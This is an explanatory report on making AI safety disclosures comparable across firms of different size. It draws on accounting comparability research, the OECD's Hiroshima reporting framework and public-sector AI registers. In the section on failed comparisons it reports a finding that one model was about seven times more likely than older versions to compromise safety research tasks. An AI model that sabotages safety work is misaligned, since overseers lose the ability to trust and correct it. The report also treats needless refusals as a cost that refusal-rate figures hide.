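# Making safety disclosures comparable across AI developers of very different size and risk

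## What a safety disclosure contains and what makes two of them comparable

A safety disclosure is information that an organisation reports about the risks of its artificial intelligence (AI) systems and what it does to control them. The companies that train the largest models publish long technical disclosures, and some firms of only a few people, which build products on those models, report as well. Because disclosures differ in form, scope and method, readers often cannot tell whether a difference between two of them comes from the systems or from how the companies chose to write.

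The usual way to make disclosures comparable is a template, a fixed set of questions or fields that every reporting organisation fills in. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA reported that respondents to its public consultation on AI accountability largely agreed that standard, comparable documents were an important goal. But a template has to fit organisations that have little in common, starting with what they do.

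### Who reports

A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose models. Laws define these developers by the computing power used in training, and sometimes by revenue. Orrery, a hypothetical frontier developer, has 5,000 employees and a model that 200 million people use. Its staff worry about rare and very large harms, such as a user getting help with a biological weapon. They also know the model better than anyone else does, because they chose its training data and can test it without its protections, as Anthropic did with a "helpful-only" version for one test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

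An application developer builds a product on a model, often one that another company trained. Tidewell, also invented, has six employees and runs a chat service for people in emotional crisis on Orrery's model. Its staff wrote the instructions that the model receives before each conversation and chose the filters around it. All they know about the training data is what Orrery tells them. The EU's AI Act requires model providers to give such firms documentation on capabilities and limitations. But the non-profit Partnership on AI compared eight policy frameworks in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* and found that most gave little detail on what the required documents should contain. A firm like Tidewell may not even know which model answered. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 sometimes switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the middle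 of a task, and the switch appeared in a separate log entry rather than in the response.

A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services. Pennant, the last of the invented firms, is a supermarket chain with 80,000 employees, and its marketing staff use a purchased writing tool to draft slogans for weekly offers. Pennant's managers know who uses the tool and who checks the output, but they may not know whose model it runs on.

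In these examples, size does not predict risk. A bad answer from Tidewell's service could kill someone, while a bad slogan would only mean a reprint for Pennant. Risk can also rise sharply without any change in headcount, as it would if Pennant's personnel department began to sort job applications with the same tool.

Size still matters for the burden of reporting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets accounting rules for American companies, accepted in *Qualitative Characteristics of Accounting Information* (1980) that a standard can require less of a small enterprise and remain neutral, provided the full requirement would burden the enterprise more than it was worth. Applying that rule to AI by headcount alone would excuse Tidewell from the questions its users most need answered. The test has to be whether the answers are worth the burden, and for a crisis service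 they are worth a good deal.

### The documents in use

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a typical example, names the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards, describes how staff will detect that a model has reached one, and sets out the planned response. Such policies change quickly. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, so two of its models released a year apart may have faced different rules.

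A model report describes a single model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Companies also call these reports "model cards" or "system cards". In principle a system card describes a whole product, which may combine several models, but companies apply the labels loosely. The reports also vary greatly in length. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, while Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash refers readers to the previous model's card for acceptable use, evaluation approach and safety policies. Google DeepMind also publishes separate safety reports with full results and uses its cards for summaries, so comparing two companies' cards may mean comparing a summary with a full report.

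The content of disclosures varies as much as their length, even though many companies cite the same 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues as their template. NTIA gave the example of Meta, which broke down LLaMA's training data by source (67% from one web archive, 4.5% from the code site GitHub) but later described LLaMA 2's data only as a new mix from public sources. NTIA complained that readers could not distinguish "obfuscation from unknowns".

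Some disclosures cover a whole organisation. In an organisation-wide questionnaire, such as the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, an outside body asks every participant the same questions about its governance, testing and security. An incident report describes one event. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report deaths, serious injuries, cybersecurity incidents, damage to critical infrastructure and "near misses", where the harm did not occur. The AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use.

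Some disclosures also use fixed fields, though so far only for narrow subjects. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, has separate boxes for the provider's name, the model's version and any earlier model on which it depends. OpenAI entered "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" in the last box. A company that had adapted someone else's model would have to name that model there, which would show readers that the two companies are at different points in the supply chain.

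### Who reads them, and for what

A regulator reads disclosures to decide which firms need attention first, so it compares many firms at one date. Customers compare products for one use. If Tidewell's founders were choosing between Orrery's model and a rival's, they would want to know how each responds to a person who hints at suicide, and would care little about how well either writes malware. Researchers follow a risk over time or try to repeat a test, so a description of the method is more useful to them than a headline score. Rival firms look for safeguards they could copy. Outside experts also check what developers claim about their systems, and Kolt and colleagues expected that scrutiny to push the less cautious companies to spend more on safety.

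These readers might not receive the same text. Under the scheme Kolt and colleagues proposed, only governments would see the details of how a company builds its models. Outside experts would see information on risks and safeguards, and so would other developers, but only if they contribute their own reports.

A single set of company accounts cannot always support every comparison investors want to make. Some want to compare a company with its own past, others with competitors in the same country or across the world. Staff of the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the IFRS accounting rules that listed companies in the EU must use, reached this conclusion in *Comparability of disclosures* (2015). The designer of a template for AI safety disclosures likewise has to choose which readers' comparisons to put first.

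### Comparability, uniformity and consistency

The FASB defined comparability in 1980 as the quality of information that lets users "identify similarities in and differences between two sets of economic phenomena". The same definition works for AI systems and their management. Two safety disclosures are comparable if a reader can use them to identify the real similarities and differences between the two organisations.

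Comparability is a relation between two or more pieces of information, so no report is comparable on its own. The FASB also explained what a valid comparison needs. To judge whether a man is overweight, one compares him with other men of his height, because height and sex affect weight, and ignores his intelligence, which does not. Similarly, to compare how often two chatbots refuse harmful requests, one has to hold the difficulty of the requests constant but can ignore when each company was founded.

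De Franco, Kothari and Verdi (2011), in *The Benefits of Financial Statement Comparability*, gave the idea a more exact form. They treated a firm's accounting as a function that turns events into statements:

financial statementsᵢ = fᵢ(economic eventsᵢ)

Two firms i and j have comparable accounting if their functions fᵢ and fⱼ are similar, so that the same events would produce similar statements at either firm. For AI, the input is the facts about a system and the output is the disclosure. When the output is an answer to a question, the definition must also require that different facts produce different answers. If every firm answers "yes" to "Do you test your systems for safety?", whatever its tests consist of, the functions are identical and the reader learns nothing. The FASB's wording guards against this because it covers differences as well as similarities.

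Comparability is different from uniformity, which means that everyone uses the same questions and methods. FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) states that "Comparability is not uniformity." Comparable reports must show real differences as well as similarities. The IASB's staff gave the example of two airlines that both list "aircraft" as an asset, though one flies freight over long distances and the other flies passengers on short hops, with different wear and different costs. The shared label is useful only if readers also learn what the planes are used for.

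Safety templates make the same mistake easy. Suppose Tidewell and Pennant both tick "yes" beside "A human oversees the system's output". At Tidewell, a trained counsellor watches live conversations and can step in within a minute. At Pennant, a marketing assistant skims the week's slogans on a Friday. The same answer describes very different oversight. If the template also asks how the firm tests for help with biological weapons, Orrery fills thirty pages, while Pennant writes that it uses a slogan tool and runs no such test. Those answers look very different, but they accurately show how the two firms differ. A scorer who counted filled pages would wrongly judge the first pair of answers more comparable than the second.

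Consistency means using the same methods, usually from one period to the next. AI companies often change theirs, sometimes for good reason, since old tests become too easy. Google warned in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that it had improved its evaluations and that the results were "not directly comparable" with those in earlier Gemini cards. In accounting, a company that changes its method discloses the effect of the change. OpenAI does something similar in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), listing new scores for older models beside those of the new one. It notes that the older models' scores come from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions it first released.

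A difference in method makes disclosures less comparable only when it would produce different answers from the same facts. De Franco and colleagues pointed out that two firms can value their inventory by different rules, one using the newest purchase prices and the other the oldest, and still report the same figure as long as prices and inventory levels hold steady. The FASB's claim that consistent methods are necessary, though not sufficient, for comparability therefore seems slightly too strong.

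### Three ways to fail, and two firms that report 99%

Two reports may not be comparable because they cover different things, they measure the same thing differently, or one of them is false. Suppose Orrery and Tidewell each report a "99% refusal rate", meaning its AI declined 99 of every 100 harmful requests in a test.

The first thing to compare is what each firm tested, and for which risks. Orrery's staff tested the bare model on requests about weapons and hacking. Tidewell's staff tested their finished product, with its instructions and filters, on requests for methods of self-harm. Even if both figures are correct, a reader cannot use them to rank the two firms. Similar mismatches occur within a single real document. OpenAI ran its main safety tests of GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards that surround the model in use, but ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for minors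 in place. This choice affects the score, since Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. xAI states in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) that it tested the model as a single agent unless it says otherwise, although customers can also run it as several agents together.

Suppose both firms now test their finished products on self-harm requests, so that coverage matches. Orrery's testers write 1,000 requests that disguise their purpose, and its product refuses 990. Tidewell's testers take 1,000 harmful requests from their own records, 950 blunt and 50 disguised. Its product refuses all the blunt ones and 40 of the disguised ones, also 990 in total. Both firms report a 99% refusal rate, even though Tidewell's product refuses only 80% of disguised requests and Orrery's refuses 99%.

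The laboratories' published figures cannot be converted to a common scale because they use different measures. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to extract forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Anthropic reports the share of responses that were harmless, which was 97.84% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*, a summary of that model's system card. Google gives only the change from a previous model, such as −0.33% for one test with images.

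The FASB thought differences of method were relatively easy to fix, since a reader who knows the method can adjust for it. Tidewell could make most of that adjustment possible by adding one line that gives the split between blunt and disguised requests. A measure that omits something relevant is harder to fix. The FASB's example was two investment managers who had made equal gains on the shares they sold, though one also still held shares that had risen steeply. Comparing only the gains on sold shares would miss that difference. A refusal rate has the same defect because it omits needless refusals. A chatbot that refuses everything scores 100%, and at Tidewell every needless refusal turns away a person in distress. Google and OpenAI therefore also test how often their models refuse legitimate requests.

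Finally, suppose the two firms use the same requests and the same grading. Tidewell ran its test in March. In June Orrery updated the underlying model, nobody at Tidewell repeated the test, and the true rate is now 93%. The two reports still look comparable, though nobody lied. The largest companies also publish honest errors. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after it published the card, because it had set up the original run wrongly. It could find the fault because it could rerun the test, which outsiders often cannot do. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, found that several of the card's strongest results depended on internal tools or on settings that the public cannot use, and that OpenAI and Google had similar habits. It also objected that Anthropic reported beneath a reassuring headline that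 Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. A hurried reader can come away from such a passage with the wrong ranking even if every sentence in it is accurate.

Tighter wording in the template would not have exposed Tidewell's stale figure. Someone would have had to run the test again.

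## What happened when large and small organisations answered the same questions

Frontier developers and firms of fewer than ten people have answered the same questions in the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). G7 leaders began that process in May 2023, and by the end of the year the group had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to monitor how organisations applied the code. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries in the summer of 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). When it opened the finished version in February 2025, the OECD (2025) announced that companies could now provide "comparable information"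 on how they manage AI risks.

The framework is the closest thing to a direct test of a single template, and several teams have studied the results. However, it is not a controlled experiment. Organisations volunteered, and nobody checked whether their answers were accurate.

### Thirty-nine open questions

Version 1 had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about those systems, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it funds and what it does for society. The OECD set no format or page limit. Each respondent decided whether to describe one model or the whole company, and how much technical detail to give.

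Almost any organisation that used AI could qualify as a respondent. The OECD defined an advanced AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and Pennant's slogan tool would meet that definition as easily as Orrery's model. Yet Business at OECD (2025), which represents companies at the OECD, understood the framework as "aimed specifically at organizations developing the most advanced AI systems". The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19 respondents, which include OpenAI, Google and a preparatory school in South Korea.

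The most thorough study of this round is *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), most of them from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations. They read the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025, gathered 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for developers, deployers and civil-society groups. The survey is the weakest part, because the team recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group to reply. Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which filed reports, and one author has since moved to Amazon's cloud business. These ties matter little for the study's counts, but somewhat more for its interpretation of why companies wrote as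 they did.

Eighteen of the 24 organisations were large, with 250 or more employees. Three were medium-sized, with 50 to 249, and three were micro enterprises with fewer than ten. None had between 10 and 49. One of the micro enterprises, the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, used its report to outline how it advises clients. So the round included hardly any firms like Tidewell, and any evidence it offers about small application developers comes from only a few cases.

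The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Size was a poor guide to length, as a selection from the full list by Bogen and colleagues shows:

| Organisation | Size | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Large | 60 |
| TELUS Digital | Large | 43 |
| OpenAI | Large | 30 |
| KYP.ai | Medium | 27 |
| MGOIT | Micro | 22 |
| Fayston Preparatory School | Medium | 14 |
| Anthropic | Large | 10 |
| Data Privacy and AI | Micro | 9 |

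A report's length was also a poor guide to its content. TELUS Digital wrote the second-longest report, even though it marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

The subject of the answers matters more for comparison than their length. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined company policies with documentation of particular models, and one took a more model-specific approach. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the other ten mixed the two or did something else. Of the 276 possible pairs among the 24 reports, only 43 contain two organisations that both wrote mainly as developers or both mainly as deployers. In the other pairs, answers to a question about testing may differ because one company tests models it has trained and the other checks a product it has bought.

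The wording of the questions made this worse. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", and respondents often confirmed that they did X without describing it. Companies tended to mention that they had a privacy policy, for instance, but gave little detail on how they kept personal information out of training data. Organisations described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave an error rate or a benchmark score. Most also did not separate current practices from those they were piloting or planning. If Tidewell had written "counsellors review high-risk conversations", a hospital thinking of recommending the service could not have told whether the reviews had begun.

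### Links from large firms, direct answers from small ones

Bogen and colleagues found that some of the companies with the most staff and public attention gave less detail than they could have. Some developers of large models wrote at length about their institutions and procedures, but relied on policies and system cards they had already published and stayed vague about how the policies worked in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that pointed to external links. The team suggested that such companies may "curate transparency through managed documentation ecosystems", that is, send readers to documents whose content and timing the company controls.

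A more innocent explanation is that a company that has just published a long system card has little reason to write it all again. The framework's designers also wanted to spare global organisations duplicate work. Anthropic's ten-page report for the OECD is far shorter than its recent model cards. The reports alone do not show which motive mattered more.

About a third of the reports used external links extensively, and about a third sent readers back to earlier answers in the same report. External links make comparison harder because the reader has to find the relevant passage in a document written for another purpose, then do the same for the next company. The company may also edit or delete the page, so that a researcher who returns a year later cannot recover the original answer. Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies answer within the form, even if they have to copy and paste,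 and add a short explanation to any link.

Smaller organisations had fewer documents to link to and more often answered directly. Many smaller developers wrote in detail about risk assessment and testing, where they had technical strengths, but said little about governance. Bogen and colleagues thought this might reflect limited resources and less mature processes. These developers may also have had little governance to describe. At a firm of six, the person who would chair a risk committee may also have written the code, so the firm would have little to say about committees and reporting lines even if that person managed risk well. Some small firms instead cited as many standards as they could, apparently to look more mature than their size suggested, while others mixed in advertising.

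Answers also differed by industry. Telecommunications operators and IT services firms described AI as another matter for their existing ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews, and wrote little about risks specific to AI.

The OECD also published its own analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms tended to concentrate on society-wide risks and had more advanced evaluation methods. Larger firms were also the ones piloting watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content. These findings are plausible, but the OECD had not verified the answers, so it could not fully tell whether a firm had better practices or had only described them better. The summary also notes that companies that serve consumers publish model cards, while those that sell to other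 businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. A supplier with a thin public report may therefore have already given its customers a detailed private one.

### What the open format was good for

A strict form would have had its own problems. Bogen and colleagues pointed out that identical demands on every organisation can be "irrelevant, impossible, or misleading". Suppose the OECD had asked every respondent to rate its control over training data from one to five. Tidewell has never seen its model's training data, so it would accurately answer "one", but that would look like negligence next to Orrery's "five". An open question lets Tidewell explain that another company trained the model. The broad scope also allowed firms to take part that worked with small language models or with models whose weights anyone can download. A questionnaire for frontier developers might have discouraged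 them.

Several participants valued the work of preparing a report as much as the report itself. Legal, technical and executive staff had to agree on what their terms meant and who was responsible for what. A company would get these benefits even if no outsider ever compared its report with another.

The freedom to decide what to include and how to present it helped small firms less than it might seem. People whom Bogen and colleagues consulted said these decisions took time, and that small firms in particular might lack the staff and policy knowledge to make them. Many firms in the middle of the supply chain also could not see what their suppliers did, and flexibility in how they answered did not give them that information. An open question can help Tidewell avoid giving a misleading answer, but it can also take more hours to answer than a closed one.

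Flexibility did not guarantee participation either. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework filed a report. Some specialised firms assumed it was meant only for developers of large models.

### The objection to ranking

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed 11 of the first 19 respondents, mainly Japanese companies along with four American ones. An account of the work on the OECD's website, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, lists five audiences that companies had in mind: international bodies, governments, business partners, the general public and their own employees. A report meant to reassure a client about liability will read differently from one meant to attract students looking for jobs, even if the two companies manage risk in the same way. Organisations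 also used words such as "safety" and "robustness" in different senses, and the researchers proposed a shared glossary.

At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, the researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants objected strongly. They feared that simple rankings would distort incentives, discourage firms from taking part and reward them for looking good instead of being open. The OECD reported a similar worry that ranking could penalise honesty. This is a real danger when answers are unverified, because a firm that admits it has no plan for incidents would score below one that falsely claims to have one.

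The firms that objected were the ones that would have been ranked. Bogen and colleagues observed that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their weak points, but also that companies with strong practices gain little reputation from reporting if outsiders cannot tell them from the rest. The objection to a single score does not apply to every comparison. For example, a customer can check which of two suppliers has named someone to stop an unsafe release without ranking either overall.

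### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The main change is a distinction between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role (OECD, 2026). Tidewell, which has never trained a model, should no longer have to work out how a question about training runs applies to it. The OECD also simplified the structure, particularly for small and medium-sized enterprises, and added questions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence from their users.

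The reporting framework still has its seven sections. In its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD combined open questions with yes/no questions that had an optional box for explanation, and estimated that the form would take three to four hours. In the version now in use, several questions pair tick-boxes with free text. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. Bogen and colleagues had recommended much of this, including guidance by role and a mix of structured and open questions. They had also suggested a separate "HAIP-lite" for organisations that might struggle with the full form.

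Where the explanation is optional, though, a tick-box can still hide the difference between Tidewell's trained counsellor and Pennant's Friday skim.

The pilot's rules required respondents to answer every question. OECD staff checked that each organisation had done so, that its links worked and that it was based in an eligible country, but they did not check the substance of the answers. A completion rate near 100% would therefore be a result of the rules and weak evidence of quality, since an organisation can answer every question while saying very little. The rules allowed the OECD to remove an organisation from its public list for knowingly giving inaccurate information or for letting more than a year pass without a new report.

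The revision also makes it harder to follow one company over time. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026), in a guide for new participants, warns that some questions within the sections differ from those in version 1. The guide also summarises a Canadian toolkit that identifies the three actions in the code that small firms find hardest. One concerns technical standards. The other two are assessing risks before adopting a system and watching for incidents afterwards, and someone choosing a crisis service would want to know about both. A shorter form makes reporting easier, but small firms must still do this work before they can report it.

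Large developers may also have more material ready. The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the new questions with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, and published the results in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. It found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or roughly 46% of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partly. A developer that has signed the code can reuse much of its evidence, while a firm like Tidewell, which trains no model and has not signed the code, has less evidence on file.

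### Who reported under the new version

The Japanese ministry counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0 by the time of the launch. The OECD encouraged them to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next review. It received 31 reports between June and September and published them on 2 October. The respondents included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, along with the Paris transport operator RATP and the Romanian micro enterprise MGOIT.

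Only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged to report had filed under version 2.0 by the end of November, based on a comparison of the pledge list with the OECD's register. Amazon, Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando were among those that had not. About ten others, including Anthropic and NTT, had reported without appearing on the pledge list, and four more newcomers filed in November. The OECD will now consider reports filed up to 15 January 2027 in its full analysis.

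About half of the 31 organisations had not reported in 2025, so the framework did reach new participants. A simpler form may not be the only reason, since encouragement from a government at home may bring in as many firms as better questions do. Nine of the 31 were French, up from none in 2025, and France held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched version 2.0. Japan, which began the Hiroshima process, had the largest group in the first round, with nine of 24 organisations.

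*Governing agentic AI*, the second of the OECD's two early analyses of the new reports, shows the comparisons that the more structured format makes possible. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Of those, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they include agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime. Eight describe assessments of the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. One of the eight is a micro enterprise that checks each tool for, among other things, "what it could do without human action".

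Asking first who has agents is an improvement because it separates the five organisations that have none, and so need no controls for them, from those that have agents but report no controls. Eight organisations with agents reported assessing the whole system, but it is unclear whether the other 18 don't do this or just didn't mention it. A tick-box on that point would have shown which of them claimed to do it.

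### Government departments with one form

Public bodies are a useful test of whether matching questions to a role will solve the problem, because most of them are deployers and they report to the same government on the same form. In Britain, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks them for a short plain-language summary of each algorithmic tool and a fuller account of who is responsible for it, how it affects decisions, what data it uses and what risks it carries. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the standard. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the public register had only 33 records that January. When the National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in 2023, 32 of the 87 that replied had already deployed AI. These figures do not give a completion rate, which would require a list of every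 tool that should have a record.

American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses under a 2020 executive order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined an early round of these inventories in a December 2023 report. Twenty of the 23 agencies reviewed had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 provided comprehensive information on every use, while the other 15 left gaps or made errors. Some agencies omitted required fields, such as a project's stage, and some listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

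Without the project's stage, a reader cannot tell whether a system is planned or already working. This omission was also common in the first Hiroshima reports. Disagreement over what counts as AI also distorts the totals. If one department lists its email spam filter and another does not, the first will appear to use more AI even if both bought the same software.

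## How to measure whether reports are comparable

Measuring comparability means separating differences in the facts, such as how much AI two agencies use, from differences in how they report them. The way to do that is to hold the facts constant and see how much the reports still differ.

De Franco and colleagues noted in 2011 that regulators, textbooks and researchers all stressed comparability but defined it only in general terms. They proposed a quantitative measure, which has since become the usual one in accounting research.

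### One firm's events, two firms' accounts

No two firms face exactly the same events, so comparing their statements directly can't isolate the difference in accounting. De Franco and colleagues instead estimated each firm's accounting function, its way of turning events into statements, and calculated the earnings that two firms' functions would produce from the same events.

To do this they needed a single number for "events" and another for "statements". For events they used the firm's stock return over a quarter, since the share price responds to news about the firm, its industry and the whole economy. For statements they used quarterly earnings, divided by the firm's market value at the start of the quarter so that large and small firms are on one scale. They then fitted a straight line for each firm i over the previous 16 quarters:

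Earningsᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢ × Returnᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here α is the firm's expected earnings in a quarter when its share price does not move, β is how much earnings change with the return, and ε is the part of earnings the line does not explain. The fitted α and β are a crude summary of how the firm accounts for events.

The next step is to put firm i's returns through both firms' lines. The comparability score is the average gap between the two sets of predicted earnings, with a minus sign in front so that a higher score means more comparable accounting:

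Comparabilityᵢⱼ = −(1/16) × Σₜ |(αᵢ + βᵢ × Returnᵢₜ) − (αⱼ + βⱼ × Returnᵢₜ)|

The best possible score is zero. This example uses four quarters instead of 16. Firm i has an intercept of 0.01 and a slope of 0.10, and firm j has an intercept of 0.02 and a slope of 0.05.

| Firm i's return | Earnings on firm i's line | Earnings on firm j's line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
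| 0% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.000 |

The gaps add up to 0.030, so their average is 0.0075 and the score is −0.0075. The two firms' accounting would produce quarterly earnings that differ by an average of 0.75% of market value. That is fairly close, given that the median gap in a random sample of 635,777 pairs of American firms in 2005 was 2.7%.

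### What the measure picked up

Firms in the same industry had more comparable accounts. The average gap was 2.7% between two banks and 4.2% between a bank and a manufacturer. Firms of similar size also had more comparable accounts. The average gap was 5.6% when both firms came from the largest fifth by market value or both came from the smallest fifth, and 6.7% when one came from each.

De Franco and colleagues also checked whether the score matched the judgement of stock analysts. They collected 1,000 analyst reports and recorded which other firms each analyst had used as benchmarks. When a firm's comparability score was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation across the sample), the chance that an analyst would use it as a benchmark rose from 50% to 55%. This effect was modest, and closeness in size mattered more.

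The results for forecasts were larger. When comparability was one standard deviation higher, earnings forecasts were about 23% more accurate, and analysts covering the same firm disagreed less, with 27% less dispersion in their forecasts. More comparable firms also had slightly more analysts, about half an analyst extra for a firm with five.

De Franco and colleagues also found that analysts' errors about two firms were more alike when the firms' accounts were more comparable. They had expected this, because two firms with similar accounting may leave the same debts off their books, and an analyst who trusts both will then be wrong about both in the same direction. A safety template could mislead its readers in the same way. If it requires every developer to report a refusal rate but not needless refusals, the reports will be easy to compare, but they will all make chatbots that refuse too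 often look better than they are.

None of this proves that comparable accounts cause better forecasts. De Franco and colleagues raised two other explanations for the link and could not rule out either. Innovative firms might both keep unusual accounts and be hard to predict, or analysts might press the firms they follow to adopt more familiar methods. The researchers also did not study what comparability costs a firm or how a firm could increase it.

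### Doubts about the stock return

The measure uses the stock return as a stand-in for events, and there is reason to doubt that it is a good one. In the 2011 sample the return explained only 7% of the variation in the median firm's earnings. Hopkins, in *Discussion of “Relative Effects of IFRS Adoption and IFRS Convergence on Financial Statement Comparability”*, argued that part of the problem is timing, since investors learn of many events well before accountants record them. If American and international standard-setters each found a different way to record news sooner, earnings would follow returns more closely under both sets of rules, and the score could rise even though the rules were no more alike. De Franco and colleagues had tried adding the previous quarter's return to the line, with similar results. That deals with a simple delay but not with Hopkins's wider complaint that relevance,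 timeliness and clarity all affect the link between earnings and returns, so a change in the score might reflect any of them.

Hopkins also noted that the score changes mechanically with the volatility of returns. If firm i's returns in the example above had been −25%, −5%, 15% and 35%, they would have had the same average but twice the spread. The average gap would have grown from 0.0075 to about 0.0113, although neither firm had changed its accounts.

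Klein (2018), in *Discussion of “Financial Statement Comparability and the Efficiency of Acquisition Decisions”*, raised a related worry about a study that found buyers did better in company takeovers when the target's accounts were more comparable. Klein thought the score might instead be measuring how risky the target was. The original data give some support to this kind of doubt. The average gap was 3.7% when two firms both made profits or both made losses, and 7.1% when one made a profit and the other a loss. That difference is bigger than the one for size, even though a profitable firm and a loss-making one may follow exactly the same accounting rules.

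The most serious problem for template designers is that the score only tests whether like things look alike. If a regulator made every firm report quarterly earnings of 1% of its market value, whatever had happened, both firms' lines would be flat and identical, and every pair would get a perfect score of zero. Hopkins therefore urged researchers to study cases where different things should look different.

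*The Costs of Decreased Financial Statement Comparability* (Michels, Paul and Zhang, 2026) avoids using stock returns by looking at a single kind of event, a lease. Since 2019, American rules and international rules (IFRS) have treated the same lease differently in the income statement. For example, a retailer might have sales of 100, rent of 10 on its shops and other running costs of 60. Under American rules, with an ordinary operating lease, its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA, a popular measure of profit) are 30. Under IFRS, the rent is replaced by depreciation and interest, which EBITDA excludes, so EBITDA is 40. Net profit is nearly the same under both sets of rules.

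Michels and colleagues then compared analysts who followed firms under both sets of rules with analysts who followed firms under only one. After the change, those who followed both became less likely to forecast EBITDA at all. The effect seemed to come from differences between firms rather than from the break in each IFRS firm's own history. This makes sense, since an analyst can adjust for a break once but has to adjust again for every comparison across the two systems. This is also better evidence of cause than the 2011 correlations, because all the analysts faced the new lease rules at the same time.

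The same lease rules show why a single overall score can mislead. Michels and colleagues cite Altamuro, Chen and Li (2025), who found that American and international accounts had become more comparable overall because both systems now put leases on the balance sheet. The rules made debts easier to compare but made EBITDA harder to compare.

### Counting what two reports have in common

An older approach is to compare the inputs to the reports instead of the outcome. Researchers count two firms as comparable if they use the same accounting methods or report the same line items. Bradshaw, Miller and Serafeim (2009), for example, looked at whether a firm's accounting methods were unusual for its industry.

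Hoitash, Hoitash and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure of Financial Statement Benchmarking*, counted shared lines. Rodrigo Verdi, one of the three authors of the 2011 measure, also worked on this one. The formula is the number of lines that appear in both firms' statements, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. CFA Institute's *For the Analyst* (2024), the team's own summary for investors, gives the case of a firm with 270 items and a peer with 220, of which 200 overlap:

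200 / (270 + 220 − 200) = 0.69

By this measure, Colgate-Palmolive scores 0.77 with Procter & Gamble but only 0.69 with Unilever, probably because Unilever reports under IFRS. It scores 0.82 with Coca-Cola, which is in a different business. Analysts made more accurate forecasts when the peers they chose overlapped more with the firm they were studying. Overlap in the income statement went with better forecasts of earnings but not of debt, and the reverse was true for the balance sheet. A safety template should likewise have a score for each section, because someone choosing between two crisis services gains little from knowing that both suppliers answered the questions about watermarks.

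Counting takes little work when the data are already in fixed fields. Many listed companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable label to each figure. *An XBRL-Based Measure of Financial Statement Comparability* reports that a measure built on XBRL captures information that older measures miss.

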